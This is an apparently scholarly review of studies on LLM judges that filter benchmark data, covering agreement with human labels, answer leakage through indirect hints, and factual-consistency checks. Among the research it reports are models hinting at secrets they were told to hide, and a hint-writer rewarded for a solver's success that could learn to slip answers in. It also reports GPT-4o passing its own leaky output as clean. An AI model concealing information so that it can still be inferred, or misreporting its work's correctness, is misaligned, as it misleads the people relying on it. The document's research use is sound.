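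The paper calls GPT-4o's agreement substantially higher and puts the gap at 10 points in its introduction, but the reported values differ by 7. With 670 pairs, each value has a sampling error of at least about ±0.07. The comparison is somewhat more precise than that because both models judged the same pairs, but it would still be unwise to rely on the gap.

*ARHN* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested three sizes of Qwen3, an open-weight model family, on the same kind of task. Each model extracted an answer from the passage before judging it. Two assessors independently labelled 500 pairs, again without seeing the models' verdicts, and settled their disagreements by discussion. Kappa was 0.312 for the 8-billion-parameter model, 0.341 for the 14-billion and 0.373 for the 32-billion.

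Although these kappas are close, the models would reject very different numbers of passages if used as filters. Out of ten hard negatives per query, the 8-billion-parameter model reclassified an average of 3.1 as correct passages, and the 32-billion-parameter model reclassified an average of 1.6.

The difference also affected the search models that Choi and colleagues trained on the data. The models' scores for ranking documents, on a scale from 0 to 1, were 0.508 with no cleaning, 0.501 after cleaning by the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.521 after cleaning by the 32-billion-parameter model. So a judge with a kappa of 0.37 can be good enough to improve training data. Errors matter more in a benchmark, because one leaked answer can turn a wrong response into a right one on a test of a few hundred questions, whereas one mislabelled example among hundreds of thousands hardly affects a trained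 model.

Some of the disagreement probably comes from how the task is defined. In Choi and colleagues' pipeline, a hard negative counts as a false negative only if it answers the query more directly than the original correct passage does. The pipeline removes other hard negatives that contain an answer, without reclassifying them. For a query about normal eye pressure and glaucoma, the original passage gives a range of 12 to 21 mmHg, and the pipeline removed two hard negatives that give 10 to 21 mmHg. An assessor asked to find false negatives could reasonably include both, since they answer the query about as well as the original. The paper does not make clear whether removed passages counted as flagged in the kappa calculation. If they did not, passages like these would have lowered kappa even though the model had found the answer in them.

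Other disagreements are plain errors. One query in the data that Thakur and colleagues checked was which of two magazines, *Latin Mass Magazine* or *Saveur*, is a food magazine. GPT-4o flagged a passage about *Food & Wine*, which is a food magazine but not one of the two options. A distractor filter that made this error would reject the kind of passage its builder wants.

### How the choice of sample changes kappa

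GPT-4o did much better in *Right Answers, Wrong States* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which presents a benchmark for teams of AI agents that share information. In the benchmark, GPT-4o decides which of several short factual statements a text supports. The researchers compared its decisions with those of two human annotators on 50 items, each with two genuine and two misleading statements. The annotators were not told about the even split. GPT-4o agreed with one annotator on 88% of the 200 statements (kappa 0.76) and with the other on 84% (kappa 0.68). The two annotators agreed with each other on 92% (kappa 0.84). The main text gives 0.84 as GPT-4o's kappa, but the appendix shows that this is the value for the two annotators.

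Matching a short statement to a text is easier than deciding whether a long passage discloses the answer. The even split also raises kappa by itself, because with half the statements genuine, chance agreement is about 50%, the lowest it can be when two competent raters use two labels. Most candidates for a benchmark are sound, so chance agreement on them is higher.

The table shows how one judge's results change as faults become rarer. The judge has the same 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity as in the invented run in the first section.

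| Share of passages that are faulty | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 87.5% | 0.75 |
| 10% | 93.5% | 0.68 |
| 4% | 94.4% | 0.51 |
| 1% | 94.9% | 0.22 |

The judge is equally good in every row. Raw agreement rises because sound passages, which this judge handles better, make up more of the sample. Kappa falls because chance agreement rises faster than raw agreement.

This effect could account for most of the gap between the two results for GPT-4o. If GPT-4o were right about 86% of the positive cases and 86% of the negative ones, its kappa would be 0.72 on an evenly split sample and 0.40 on a sample with 7% positives. Wan and colleagues found an average of 0.72, and Thakur and colleagues found a value close to 0.40. Thakur and colleagues don't report the share of positives in their 670 pairs, but 7% is plausible because they drew the pairs from queries with at least one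 detected false negative, and 77% of such queries had only one or two, usually among 15 to 25 hard negatives. The tasks also differ, so we can't be sure that the underlying accuracy was the same, but the two kappas alone are not evidence that it was different.

GPT-4o-mini shows an even wider spread. In *Verified Misguidance* (2026), a study of how AI search tools cite their sources, it reached kappas of 0.788 to 0.879 on five classification tasks, compared with 0.320 on hard negatives. The researchers checked each task on 200 stratified examples, sampled by group instead of purely at random, which usually gives rare categories a larger share. A figure for GPT-4o-mini's agreement with people is therefore useful only when the task and the sample are named.

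Another limitation of both hard-negative studies, which matters more for filtering, is that Thakur and colleagues and Choi and colleagues sampled only from queries for which a model had already found at least one false negative. This is a sensible way to save labelling time, because a random sample might contain very few positives, but it excludes queries for which the model found none, where many of the missed answers would be. The kappas therefore describe agreement only on queries already known to be difficult, and cannot be used to estimate the share of all answer-bearing passages that GPT-4o or Qwen3 would catch.

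### Narrow rules and broad ones

The highest agreement comes from a study with a very narrow definition of a leak. In *Reasoning that Travels*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave one model's written reasoning to another model to find out whether it helped only because it contained the answer. They split each piece of reasoning into ten segments and had DeepSeek-V4-Flash identify the first one that stated the correct answer, if any did. The answer had to be complete and explicit, in one continuous statement. They told the judge not to count hints or a narrowing of the options, and not to combine information from separate steps.

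The researchers inspected 50 examples from a multiple-choice dataset and 50 from a logic puzzle dataset, and agreed with the judge on all of them. This is stronger evidence than the same agreement on yes-or-no labels would be, because chance agreement was probably lower with eleven possible labels. But the paper does not say whether the researchers could see the judge's labels during the inspection. Perfect agreement on 50 examples is also compatible with a true error rate of up to about 7% in each dataset.

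The same judge did less well when the categories were looser. Cheng and colleagues also had it decide whether an unfinished piece of reasoning had helped the second model by suggesting an approach, by supplying intermediate results, or in a mixed or unclear way. The judge's label matched a manual check in 42 of 50 cases (84%), and the researchers treat these labels as coarse. The team, the judge and the type of text were the same, so the difference most likely comes from how clear the categories were.

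A narrow rule produces high agreement partly because it doesn't cover the difficult cases. A judge and human annotators who apply this rule correctly will all pass the Velin passages about elimination and the regional capital, although both passages give the answer away.

*Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader definition. It studies tests in which a model forecasts an event whose outcome the researchers already know, so the web pages the model reads must not reveal what happened. The judge, gpt-oss-120b, received the true outcome and scored each page from 0 to 4. A page scored 4 if it stated the outcome or let a reader calculate it with certainty, 3 if it allowed a strong inference or settled part of the question, and 2 if it gave only a weak signal. This scale covers much of what would count as indirect disclosure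 in a distractor.

The judge's score matched the human consensus on 76.1% of 134 documents, after the researchers merged the two lowest scores. Weighted kappa was 0.85, which is not comparable with the ordinary kappas above because it penalises near misses, such as confusing a 3 with a 4, much less than large errors. That confusion would produce a wrong verdict if the builder bans only explicit answers, but not if the builder also bans strong inferences, since both scores then lead to rejection.

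For pages that scored 4, the judge's F1 score was 0.82. F1 combines sensitivity with precision (the share of flagged pages that are real leaks), so a score of 0.82 is compatible with a sensitivity anywhere from about 70% to 100%. The result may slightly overstate the judge's accuracy because the researchers used the same 134 documents to check the prompt during development. The sample included at least 19 documents at every level, so it tests the whole scale reasonably well but doesn't represent an ordinary batch of pages.

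Models newer than GPT-4o still disagree with people where the boundary of a category is vague. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) compared several judges with human labels on whether a source supports a claim. The judges agreed with one annotator on 80.4% to 90.2% of 102 claims. GPT-5.2 flagged 12 claims that this annotator considered supported, and the researchers think it applied the category "overstated" more strictly than the annotator did. The agreement rate alone doesn't show whether GPT-5.2 misread the sources or differed from the annotator on how much overstatement the rule allows.

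### How well people agree with one another

Two human annotators both labelled 49 of those claims and agreed on 87.8% of them. This rate is within the range of the judges' agreement rates with one of the annotators, so the judges may have had little room to do better.

In *RFEval* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether models' stated reasoning is faithful, the LLM judge agreed with people about as closely as people agreed with one another. On which position a piece of reasoning takes, kappa was 0.921 for both comparisons. On identifying flaws, which is harder, it was 0.700 between people and 0.703 between people and the judge. Without the human figure for comparison, the difficulty of the task could easily be mistaken for a weakness of the judge.

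In *Lost in Delegation*, the judge agreed with the three human annotators on every pair of searches where they were unanimous. It disagreed with the majority on three pairs where the annotators were split. One of these depended on whether "film" and "short film" mean the same thing.

Low agreement between people also makes a filter harder to assess. *SciToT* (2026), a dataset of half-remembered descriptions of scientific papers, used a language model to filter the descriptions for relevance. The model's weighted kappa was 0.421 with one annotator and 0.302 with the other, and the annotators agreed with each other even less. The paper attributes the low agreement partly to skewed labels, since people rated 92.5% of the descriptions as highly relevant. It also acknowledges that the modest agreement limits conclusions about the filter.

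The table shows which studies report agreement between people.

| Study | What the judge decides | Judge with people | People with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thakur and colleagues | Does a hard negative answer the query? | κ 0.32 (GPT-4o-mini), 0.39 (GPT-4o) | Not reported |
| Choi and colleagues | The same | κ 0.31 to 0.37 (Qwen3) | Not reported; assessors settled disagreements |
| Wan and colleagues | Does a text support a short statement? | κ 0.76 and 0.68 (GPT-4o) | κ 0.84 |
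| Cheng and colleagues | Where is the full answer first stated? | 100% of 50 examples in each of two datasets (DeepSeek-V4-Flash) | Not reported |
| El Lahib and colleagues | How strongly does a page reveal the outcome? | 76% exact, weighted κ 0.85 (gpt-oss-120b) | Not reported; consensus labels |
| *Verified Misguidance* | Which category does a citation belong to? | κ 0.79 to 0.88 (GPT-4o-mini) | Krippendorff's α, a similar measure, at least 0.81 |
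| *RFEval* | What position does the reasoning take? Does it identify a flaw? | κ 0.92 and 0.70 | κ 0.92 and 0.70 |
| *Lost in Delegation* | Are two searches the same? | κ 0.65 (GPT-5.6-Luna) | κ 0.78, in a version for three raters |
| *SciToT* | How relevant is a description? | Weighted κ 0.42 and 0.30 | Lower than the judge's with either person |

The two studies of hard negatives are among those that leave the last column empty. A kappa of 0.39 would be poor if the assessors agreed with one another at 0.80, but close to human agreement if they agreed at 0.45. Choi and colleagues could have calculated the agreement between their two assessors, who labelled the pairs independently before discussing them. Thakur and colleagues' three assessors may have divided the 670 pairs among themselves, which would leave no shared pairs to compare.

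### Checks on generated material

A direct test would compare the judge's verdicts with human labels for both factual consistency and answer disclosure, using generated distractor passages that include those the judge rejected. None of these studies does this, and no such test appears to have been published. Two studies of generated benchmarks come close in different ways.

In *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory*, Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2025) generated multiple-choice questions with BenchMaker and used a language model to judge whether each question was well defined and had the right answer. The judge checked whole questions rather than passages, but its task resembles the consistency check because both protect the gold answer. The authors reviewed 80 randomly chosen questions themselves and found six faulty ones: three with a wrong answer marked as correct and three with no correct option.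 The judge flagged five questions, including three of the six faulty ones.

This is enough to work out all four counts. The judge caught three faults, missed three, wrongly flagged two sound questions and correctly accepted the other 72. It agreed with the annotators on 75 of 80 questions (94%), but a judge that accepted everything would have agreed on 92.5%. Kappa is about 0.51, and sensitivity, the share of faults caught, is 50%. With only six faults, the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from about 12% to 88%, which is too wide to show whether the judge catches most faults or misses most of them.

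The sample is small, but it has an advantage over the hard-negative studies. It was random, so faults were about as rare as in the pipeline's real output, and it included questions that the judge had passed. The authors checked the sample jointly, so there is no measure of how well two people working separately would have agreed. They conclude that the judge can partly stand in for human evaluation.

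The other study, *Delegation Intelligence in Deep Search* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), does cover generated distractor passages. It introduces a benchmark of 429 questions for models that search the web. Each question comes with supporting documents, retrieved documents that should be irrelevant, and distractors written by Claude Opus 4.6. A distractor must differ from the real evidence on a detail the question specifies. For example, if the question asks about the 2018 edition of an international standard on carbon accounting, a distractor might describe the 2006 edition. The gold answer still holds because a careful reader can see that the document is about the wrong edition.

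Several language models from different families then checked every item, and the researchers kept only those that passed all the checks. After practising on 20 other items and agreeing on written criteria, three graduate students independently reviewed 100 of the accepted items. A majority judged all the generated distractors valid in 96 items, and all the retrieved documents marked as irrelevant to be non-supporting in 95. Items contain about 4.5 distractors on average, so if each of the four failed items had just one bad distractor, about 1% of the distractors reviewed were faulty.

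This is encouraging, but it doesn't show how well the filter works because, as Yao and colleagues point out, they did not have people review the rejected items. The low fault rate among accepted items could mean that the judges caught many bad distractors or that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote few. Kappa between the judges and the reviewers would not show which, because the judges accepted all 100 items and kappa would therefore be 0, for the same reason as in the *ragR* experiment.

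The human review also checked the two requirements on different documents. The students asked whether any of the retrieved documents supported the answer or supplied a fact needed to reach it. They asked whether each generated distractor was plausible, relevant and possible to reject using information visible in the item. A distractor that stated the gold answer would presumably fail, since a reader would have no reason to reject it. But the students were not asked separately about hints, and a distractor can be wrong about one detail while giving away another. The students also saw the group the pipeline had assigned to each document, which may have made them more likely to agree with it.

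The three students in Yao and colleagues' study gave the same verdict on distractor validity for 90 of the 100 items, and the average raw agreement between any two of them was 93%. Yao and colleagues warn that this average is not corrected for chance. Applying the three-rater version of kappa to their published counts gives about 0.46, both for distractor validity and for the retrieved documents. The students were experienced annotators with written criteria and a practice round, so when nearly everything in a batch is sound, a judge with a kappa of 0.4 may agree with a human annotator almost as well as another person would.

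## Why do judges miss indirect disclosure of the answer?

A judge that agrees with people about whether a passage states the answer may still accept passages that reveal it indirectly. Experiments on stories and hints show that models write such text even when told not to. Evidence on whether judges catch it is more limited. Some causes of missed leaks follow directly from how a benchmark builder sets up the check, so no experiment is needed to establish them. Others are plausible, but the relevant experiments used other kinds of text.

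### Writers that hint at what they must hide

Generators often receive the gold answer along with an instruction not to reveal it. Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, tested how well models follow such instructions. They gave each of seven models a secret word, such as "violin" or "patience", and told it not to mention the word or hint at it. The model then wrote a story of about 450 words on a subject of its choice.

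A guesser, usually the model that wrote the stories, read two stories written with different secret words and picked the one written with a given word. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The 15 secret words make 105 pairs, and the researchers tested each pair with both words and in both orders, for about 420 trials per model. In a harder test, the guesser read one story and had up to 20 attempts to name the secret word.

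| Writer and guesser | Right story picked, writer told not to reveal the word | Right story picked, writer told to avoid all associations | Exact word named, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79.3% | 26.7% | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.1% | 25.0% | 14 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.6% | 47.5% | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.5% | 26.0% | 8 |
| Grok 4 | 63.9% | 30.3% | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.6% | 21.0% | 0 |
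| GPT-5.4 | 41.9% | 8.8% | 1 |

None of the stories contains the secret word, so a text search for it would have passed them all. But one "violin" story describes a slender stringed instrument and a bow, and one "lighthouse" story describes an old man climbing a spiral staircase to polish a great lens.

Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 scored below chance by more than luck would explain. Their stories still depended on the secret, but in a way that led the guesser to the wrong story. The stricter instruction had this effect on every model except DeepSeek, whose 47.5% is too close to 50% to distinguish from guessing. When Opus was told to avoid everything associated with "patience", it wrote about a man who smashes a plate and drives off at ninety. Holtzman and West count this as leakage too, because someone who knew about the avoidance could reverse the guesses.

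This is a much smaller problem for a benchmark, though, because a model answering a question has no reason to reverse its guess. The stricter instruction also cut the number of exact words named from 45 to 2 out of 210.

The 79% figure probably overstates the risk for distractors, because picking between two stories is easier than answering an open question and closer to answering a multiple-choice one. The freedom to choose a subject also matters. When the models wrote five-paragraph essays, which resemble factual passages more than stories do, Llama still scored 71.4%, but the four other models tested scored between 45% and 53%. But every model tested leaked more in stories when the secret was in the user's message instead of the standing instructions, and DeepSeek reached 93.6%. A pipeline may well put the gold answer in the user's message.

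### A prompt that counts only explicit statements

The simplest reason judges miss a leak is that the prompt's definition of a leak doesn't cover it. *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (Labiad, Kowalski and colleagues, 2026) provides a clear example, although it studies hints for mathematics problems rather than distractors. The team trained a small model to write hints that help a larger model solve hard problems. The training rewarded the small model whenever the larger one succeeded, so the small model could have learned to put the answers in the hints.

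To check whether the hints disclosed the answer, the researchers had Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct judge each one. The prompt tells the judge to answer "yes" if the hint states the correct answer or an equivalent value or expression, and "no" if it only describes methods or partial set-ups. It also tells the judge not to solve the problem. The judge saw the answer and the hint but not the problem, which makes it even harder to notice that the hint leads to the answer.

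The judge flagged 0.44% of the hints, and 3% of the problems had at least one flagged hint. Labiad and colleagues conclude that leaked answers cannot explain the larger model's improvement. That conclusion is reasonable for answers the hints state outright, but the check provides almost no evidence about hints from which the answer follows in one more step.

One of their problems is to count the ways to give 25 identical balls to five jugglers if nobody may hold more than seven. The answer is 926. Suppose a hint read, "Count the unused places instead. There are 1,001 arrangements, and 75 of them break the limit." The solver would then only have to subtract. Under this prompt, the judge could answer "yes", because 1,001 − 75 is equivalent to 926, or "no", because the hint is a partial set-up that never states the final value.

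A narrow rule suits hints because they are supposed to help. In a distractor pipeline, a judge that followed the same prompt would accept nearly all indirect disclosure. This follows from the rule, but we would need an experiment to find out how many passages with indirect disclosure a given generator writes.

Some checks define disclosure more broadly. The leak prompt in *Designing and Evaluating Chain-of-Hints for Scientific Question Answering* (2025) has the judge decide whether hints "reveal too much information" about the answer. This wording covers hints that let a reader infer the answer, but it leaves the judge to decide how much is too much. *Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a manual inspection of 100 hints that found none stating or semantically entailing the correct option. It also tests whether trained models can recover the answer from the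 hints.

Even a graded scale can rule out the top score for some leaks. El Lahib and colleagues capped their judge's 0-to-4 leak score at 3 when the clue was something missing from the page. One question was whether the US and Iran would go to war by 2024. A retrieved CNN article had a detailed timeline of the conflict from 1951 to 2025, with no war in it. A filter that rejected only pages scoring 4 would keep this article, even though it almost settles the question.

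### Matching words instead of drawing inferences

A judge could also miss a leak because it looks for the answer's wording rather than checking what the text implies. Some pipelines also filter by wording before the judge sees the text. *Evaluating Answer Leakage Robustness of LLM Tutors against Adversarial Student Attacks* (2026) uses a rule to search each tutor's reply for the digits of the final answer, and sends only replies that contain them to the LLM judge. The judge agreed well with two human annotators (average kappa 0.81 for tutors' replies, on 30 examples), but if the answer is 12, it never sees a reply of "a dozen" or "half of 24".

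Mozafari, Zamani and colleagues (2026), in *Inferential Question Answering*, show how much a search for the answer's wording can let through. They set out to build passages that support an answer without containing it:

1. They took existing trivia questions with hints, most of them generated by Microsoft Copilot and some written by people.
2. A trained model checked whether any word in a hint meant the same as the answer. If so, they discarded the question.
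3. They kept the five hints per question that best narrowed down the possible answers, and joined them in every selection and order. This gives 325 passages per question.
4. Three small language models tried to answer each question from each passage, and a GPT-based grader compared their answers with the gold answer. If at least one model was right, the passage counted as fully relevant.

One passage, for a question about the Spanish-speaking footballer with the most titles, describes Lionel Messi without naming him, as an Argentine who played for Barcelona and won the World Cup and several Ballon d'Or awards.

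The GPT-based grader made mistakes, so people reviewed the answers it had accepted for the development and test questions. When a passage no longer led to any correct answer, the researchers lowered its label to partially relevant. The review also exposed new leaks, because a hint could contain an answer that the grader had rejected but an annotator accepted. The researchers ran the leak filter again, which reduced the number of questions from 8,095 to 7,401. A distractor check can miss leaks in the same way if its list of acceptable answers is incomplete.

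None of the finished passages contains the answer. Yet Gemma 3 4B, a small open-weight model, gave the exact answer to 90.16% of the test questions from at least one of their passages. It had failed to answer these questions without a passage, so the clues in the passages enabled it to answer them.

This experiment shows that a word-by-word filter misses indirect disclosure. It doesn't measure how often distractors leak the answer, because the hints were written to point to it and each question had 325 chances to succeed. The filter was also a small specialised model, and a general-purpose judge with a good prompt might well recognise Messi.

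In mathematics, a reader may have to calculate the answer from the information given. Luo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) built *GeoGramBench*, a benchmark of 500 geometry problems that come with the program code for drawing their figures. They found that the code in existing problems, including some from the widely used MATH-500 set, often gave the answer away. Sometimes a coordinate was the answer, such as the radius of a circle. In other cases, a reader could compute it from the values in the code. For example, if the code places the corners of a triangle at (0, 0), (3, 0) and (0, 4), its longest side must be 5, although no 5 appears in the code.

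In Luo and colleagues' study, four experts rescaled the coordinates when the answer was explicit, and masked or changed values when a reader could calculate the answer. The researchers don't report how many leaks of each kind the experts found. The check shows that real test material can contain enough information to calculate the answer, but it doesn't show that an LLM judge would miss such leaks, because people did the checking.

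It is less certain whether capable judges rely on matching words. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), a judge decided whether models' explanations disclosed the influence of a hint. It matched the majority of three annotators on 93.6% of 500 explanations, and most of the disagreements were over weak, indirect references to the hint. A judge that relies on matching words would likely produce this pattern, but the annotators were split on the same cases, so an unclear boundary between disclosure and non-disclosure could explain it equally well.

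### Knowledge that the judge does not use

A judge that follows Gao and colleagues' ban on outside knowledge has to accept the Velin passage about the regional capital, because recognizing the disclosure depends on the outside fact that the capital is Trieste. Without such a ban, the judge may still lack that fact or fail to apply it.

Some models can infer more than others from the same clues. Given the passages that Mozafari and colleagues built, LLaMA 3.2 1B answered 40.68% of the questions correctly, Qwen 3 8B 62.50%, and Gemma 90.16%. Scoring required an exact match, so differences in wording may explain part of the gap. Still, if Qwen 3 8B were the judge and Gemma 3 4B the model under test, the judge would probably miss some passages that reveal the answer to Gemma. A judge that sees the gold answer has an easier task than these models had, because it only has to recognise the connection.

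Liu, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *ExAnte*, found a related failure when models checked their own output. They asked GPT-4o to imagine that today was a certain date and to list notable computer science papers from that year. Any paper that first appeared on or after that date counted as leakage. GPT-4o then had to decide, in the same conversation, whether its list relied on later information. The list didn't give publication dates, so the model had to recall them.

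In 294 trials, GPT-4o answered "no leakage" 161 times and "has leakage" 44 times. The other 89 were failed responses, in which it repeated its list or refused to produce another. About 235 of the 294 trials (80%) actually had leakage. Even if every failed response and every "has leakage" verdict was for a list with a leak, at least 102 of the 161 "no leakage" verdicts were wrong. When it gave a clear verdict, GPT-4o therefore caught at most 30% of the leaks. In one case, the cutoff date was 1 July 2018, but GPT-4o approved a list that included the paper on the language model BERT, which appeared in October 2018.

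The experiment shows that a model can overlook a leak when the evidence for it is outside the text. The 30% figure shouldn't be applied directly to distractors, because exact publication dates are hard to remember and a distractor judge usually has the gold answer to compare against.

Checking within the same conversation may have contributed to the missed disclosures. In a separate task on share prices, Liu and colleagues compared this method with a check by a copy of the model that hadn't seen the conversation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's leakage rate after the check was 21.3% in the same conversation and 0.1% with a fresh copy, but GPT-4o's rose from 1.5% to 19.7%. So we can't assume that Gemini would have found more leaks in NoisyBench if it had judged its passages in a new conversation.

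### Leaks split between passages

A judge that reads passages one at a time cannot detect a leak like the one in the Livia Sorn pair, however capable it is, because it never sees the two passages together. How often such leaks happen by accident is a separate question.

El Lahib and colleagues gave gpt-oss-120b all the pages that the judge had scored 0 for a question, 73.5 on average, and asked it to forecast the outcome. Its Brier score, which is 0 for perfect forecasts and 0.25 for a forecaster who always says 50%, was 0.242 with these pages and 0.244 with no pages. This is some indirect evidence that the pages did not often reveal outcomes in combination, since the forecasts should have improved if they had.

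This is only mildly reassuring, for two reasons. First, the same model was both judge and forecaster, so it could have missed the same connections in both roles. Second, web pages from many sources are less likely to reveal the answer in combination than several distractors that a generator writes for one question in a single reply.

Pages that revealed something on their own sometimes helped the forecaster more when combined. Its error was 0.129 when it received only pages scored 4, and fell to 0.108 when El Lahib and colleagues added pages scored 3. They attribute the improvement to corroboration. But adding pages scored 2 as well raised the error back to 0.128.

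### One clause in a long passage

In a long passage, the clue may be a single clause in otherwise harmless text. El Lahib and colleagues found an example on a 2016 news page that the search engine returned for a question about whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. The article itself contained no clue, but the page's list of related articles included a snippet about a launch in December 2023.

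Some pipelines show the judge only part of the text. For pages longer than 7,680 tokens, El Lahib and colleagues gave the judge only the most relevant passages. They acknowledge that this could remove scattered clues. Most distractors in NoisyBench are well over that length, so the same method would leave out a large part of each one.

A judge may also overlook brief clues in text it receives in full, since other models lose accuracy when distracting passages surround a relevant one. None of these studies measures this directly, but a researcher could insert the same clue into passages of different lengths and compare how often the judge finds it.

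### Does the judge only need to match the strongest model tested?

An indirect leak changes a score only if the model under test makes the inference. If no tested model can infer Trieste from "the regional capital", the passage works as an ordinary distractor. On this view, a builder only needs a judge as capable as the strongest model in the comparison.

For a fixed set of models this is largely right, and it saves a builder from rejecting passages over connections that only a specialist would see. But the strongest model overall may not be the strongest at every inference. In Mozafari and colleagues' tests, a 4-billion-parameter model got more from the clues than an 8-billion-parameter one. A judge would have to match each tested model on the knowledge a passage calls for and also use that ability, which Labiad and colleagues' prompt tells it not to do.

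It is also hard to show that a model cannot make an inference. Labiad and colleagues collected 1,000 problems that Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct had failed on all 128 attempts. Given 128 new attempts at each, the model solved about 19.5% of them. Only 0.23% of individual attempts succeeded, so these successes would hardly affect a benchmark that takes one answer per question, but they would matter in one that counts a question as solved if any of many attempts is correct.

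The argument is weakest for public benchmarks, because developers keep using them to test models that didn't exist when the builder ran the filter. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (2025) examined 52 benchmarks and found that at least one model family had reached 80% accuracy on 27 of them, including nearly all those released before 2025. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, which several of the pipelines used as judges, are now far behind the models under test. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (August 2026) lists GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 among the frontier models.

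A more capable reader can find a leak that a weaker one misses in the same text. Holtzman and West had Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.2 read stories by five models. For four of the five writers, Opus correctly matched stories to their secrets 9 to 12 percentage points more often than DeepSeek did, even when DeepSeek had written the stories (86.7% against 77.6%). The exception was GPT-5.4, whose stories neither reader could match to their secrets more often than chance.

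Some hidden leaks will never affect a result that anyone cares about, because developers stop reporting old benchmarks. GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, for instance, have no published scores on MATH-500 or MMLU, an older test of general knowledge. But while a benchmark is in use, a leak that only newer models can exploit raises their scores and leaves older models' scores unchanged, which looks exactly like progress on the task. A builder who relies on the strongest-model argument therefore has to name the models it covers and repeat the check when a stronger one is tested.

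## What goes wrong when the judge checks factual consistency?

A judge checking factual consistency has to compare the passage with the question, the gold answer and any supporting documents, and decide which differences matter. Most evidence on how well language models do this comes from related tasks, such as finding planted errors in reports or rating whether a text is faithful to its source.

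### Checking against memory instead of the item

A capable model may check a passage against facts it learned in training, when the rule only requires that the gold answer still hold. It can then reject harmless inventions, such as the bridge over the Danube at Madrid, and miss a real contradiction when an item is deliberately untrue. Suppose the supporting document moves the Battle of White Mountain from 1620 to 2013, to test whether models use what they are given, and the gold answer is 2013. A distractor with the real date contradicts the gold answer, but a judge that relied on memory would accept it.

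That altered date comes from an experiment by Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*. They asked nine models to turn short lists of facts about Czech and Slovak subjects into sentences. Some facts were true, some had real names or dates swapped in, and some had invented names. LLM judges then rated from 1 to 5 how faithful each text was to the supplied facts.

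People also rated 648 of the texts. The judge Kimi K3 was more lenient than they were, by 0.35 points when the facts were true but only 0.16 points when they had been swapped. The difference is small, and part of it could come from people being stricter about true facts. DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview had a larger bias. It rated texts with swapped facts 0.177 points lower than texts with true ones, while Kimi's gap was 0.049 on the same texts. DeepSeek's overall results would not have shown this bias, since about 81% of its ratings were within a point of the human ones.

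The best current judges do fairly well on texts this short. On 108 examples not used to tune the prompt, weighted kappa with the human ratings was 0.755 for Claude Opus 5, about 0.74 to 0.75 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 0.711 for Kimi and 0.350 for DeepSeek. Opus, GPT-5.6 and Kimi each matched the human rating exactly on about 70% of the examples.

Older models, including some that benchmark builders have used as judges, can have trouble ignoring what they already know. In *FaithEval*, Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4o school science questions, and it answered 96.3% correctly from memory. They then supplied a text arguing for a wrong answer, told the model to use only that text, and counted the text's answer as correct. GPT-4o's accuracy was 47.5%, compared with 95% for people on a sample.

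This experiment tested how well models answer questions rather than how well they judge texts, and some of its texts may have been defective. Only 68.9% of the texts contained the wording of the answer they were meant to support. The paper reports separate results for these texts, which suggests that the 47.5% figure also includes texts without the wording. Most models still showed a large gap on the texts that contained it.

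The opposite mistake is to check statements only against the source when the builder wants them to be true, as with the wrong options in *EpiQAL*. *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content* (2026) warns that a detector of this kind will not flag a sentence that faithfully repeats an error in its source.

### One altered detail in a mostly accurate text

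Suppose another question about Velin asks which of her two bridges opened first. The supporting document gives 1951 for the Sava bridge and 1954 for the Drava bridge. A long distractor describes both accurately except that it gives 1957 for the Sava bridge. That one wrong digit makes it look as if the Drava bridge opened first, while a wrong date for the opening of her office wouldn't affect the answer. The judge has to notice the error and recognise that it changes the answer.

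*Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (He, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested the first of these skills on 973 financial documents, most of them Chinese, with 4,123 planted errors. A model had to quote the faulty sentence and name the type of error. The table compares GPT-4o, the best model tested, with people. Recall is the share of planted errors found, and precision is the share of reported errors that were correct.

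| Type of error | GPT-4o recall | GPT-4o precision | Human recall | Human precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, such as an impossible date | 79% | 39% | 61% | 83% |
| Financial knowledge, such as a misused term | 52% | 43% | 45% | 85% |
| Reasoning, such as a figure that contradicts a table | 57% | 28% | 44% | 85% |

GPT-4o found more errors than people did, but most of its reports were wrong. Reasoning errors are closest to the bridge example, because the model has to compare statements from different places to find them. GPT-4o missed 43% of these errors, and nearly three in four of its reports in that category were false alarms.

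GPT-4o had also written the planted errors and helped filter them before experts checked them, which may have made them easier for it to find. On the other hand, He and colleagues did not test models as recent as GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5, which would probably do better.

The task was much harder with longer documents. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 40.16% for documents of about 2,500 words to 16.66% for those of about 50,000. Most NoisyBench distractors are between those lengths.

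A judge that gives a single verdict on a whole passage can easily overlook one inconsistent sentence among hundreds. In *Can We Trust the Judges?*, researchers damaged correct answers by known amounts. Methods that broke the check into steps tracked the damage better than a language model giving an overall judgement.

But some sentences are hard to check alone because they depend on earlier ones. If the distractor says, "The Drava bridge opened in 1954. The Sava bridge followed three years later," the second sentence contains no date to compare with the source. *ContextCheck* therefore shows the checking model the preceding sentences too.

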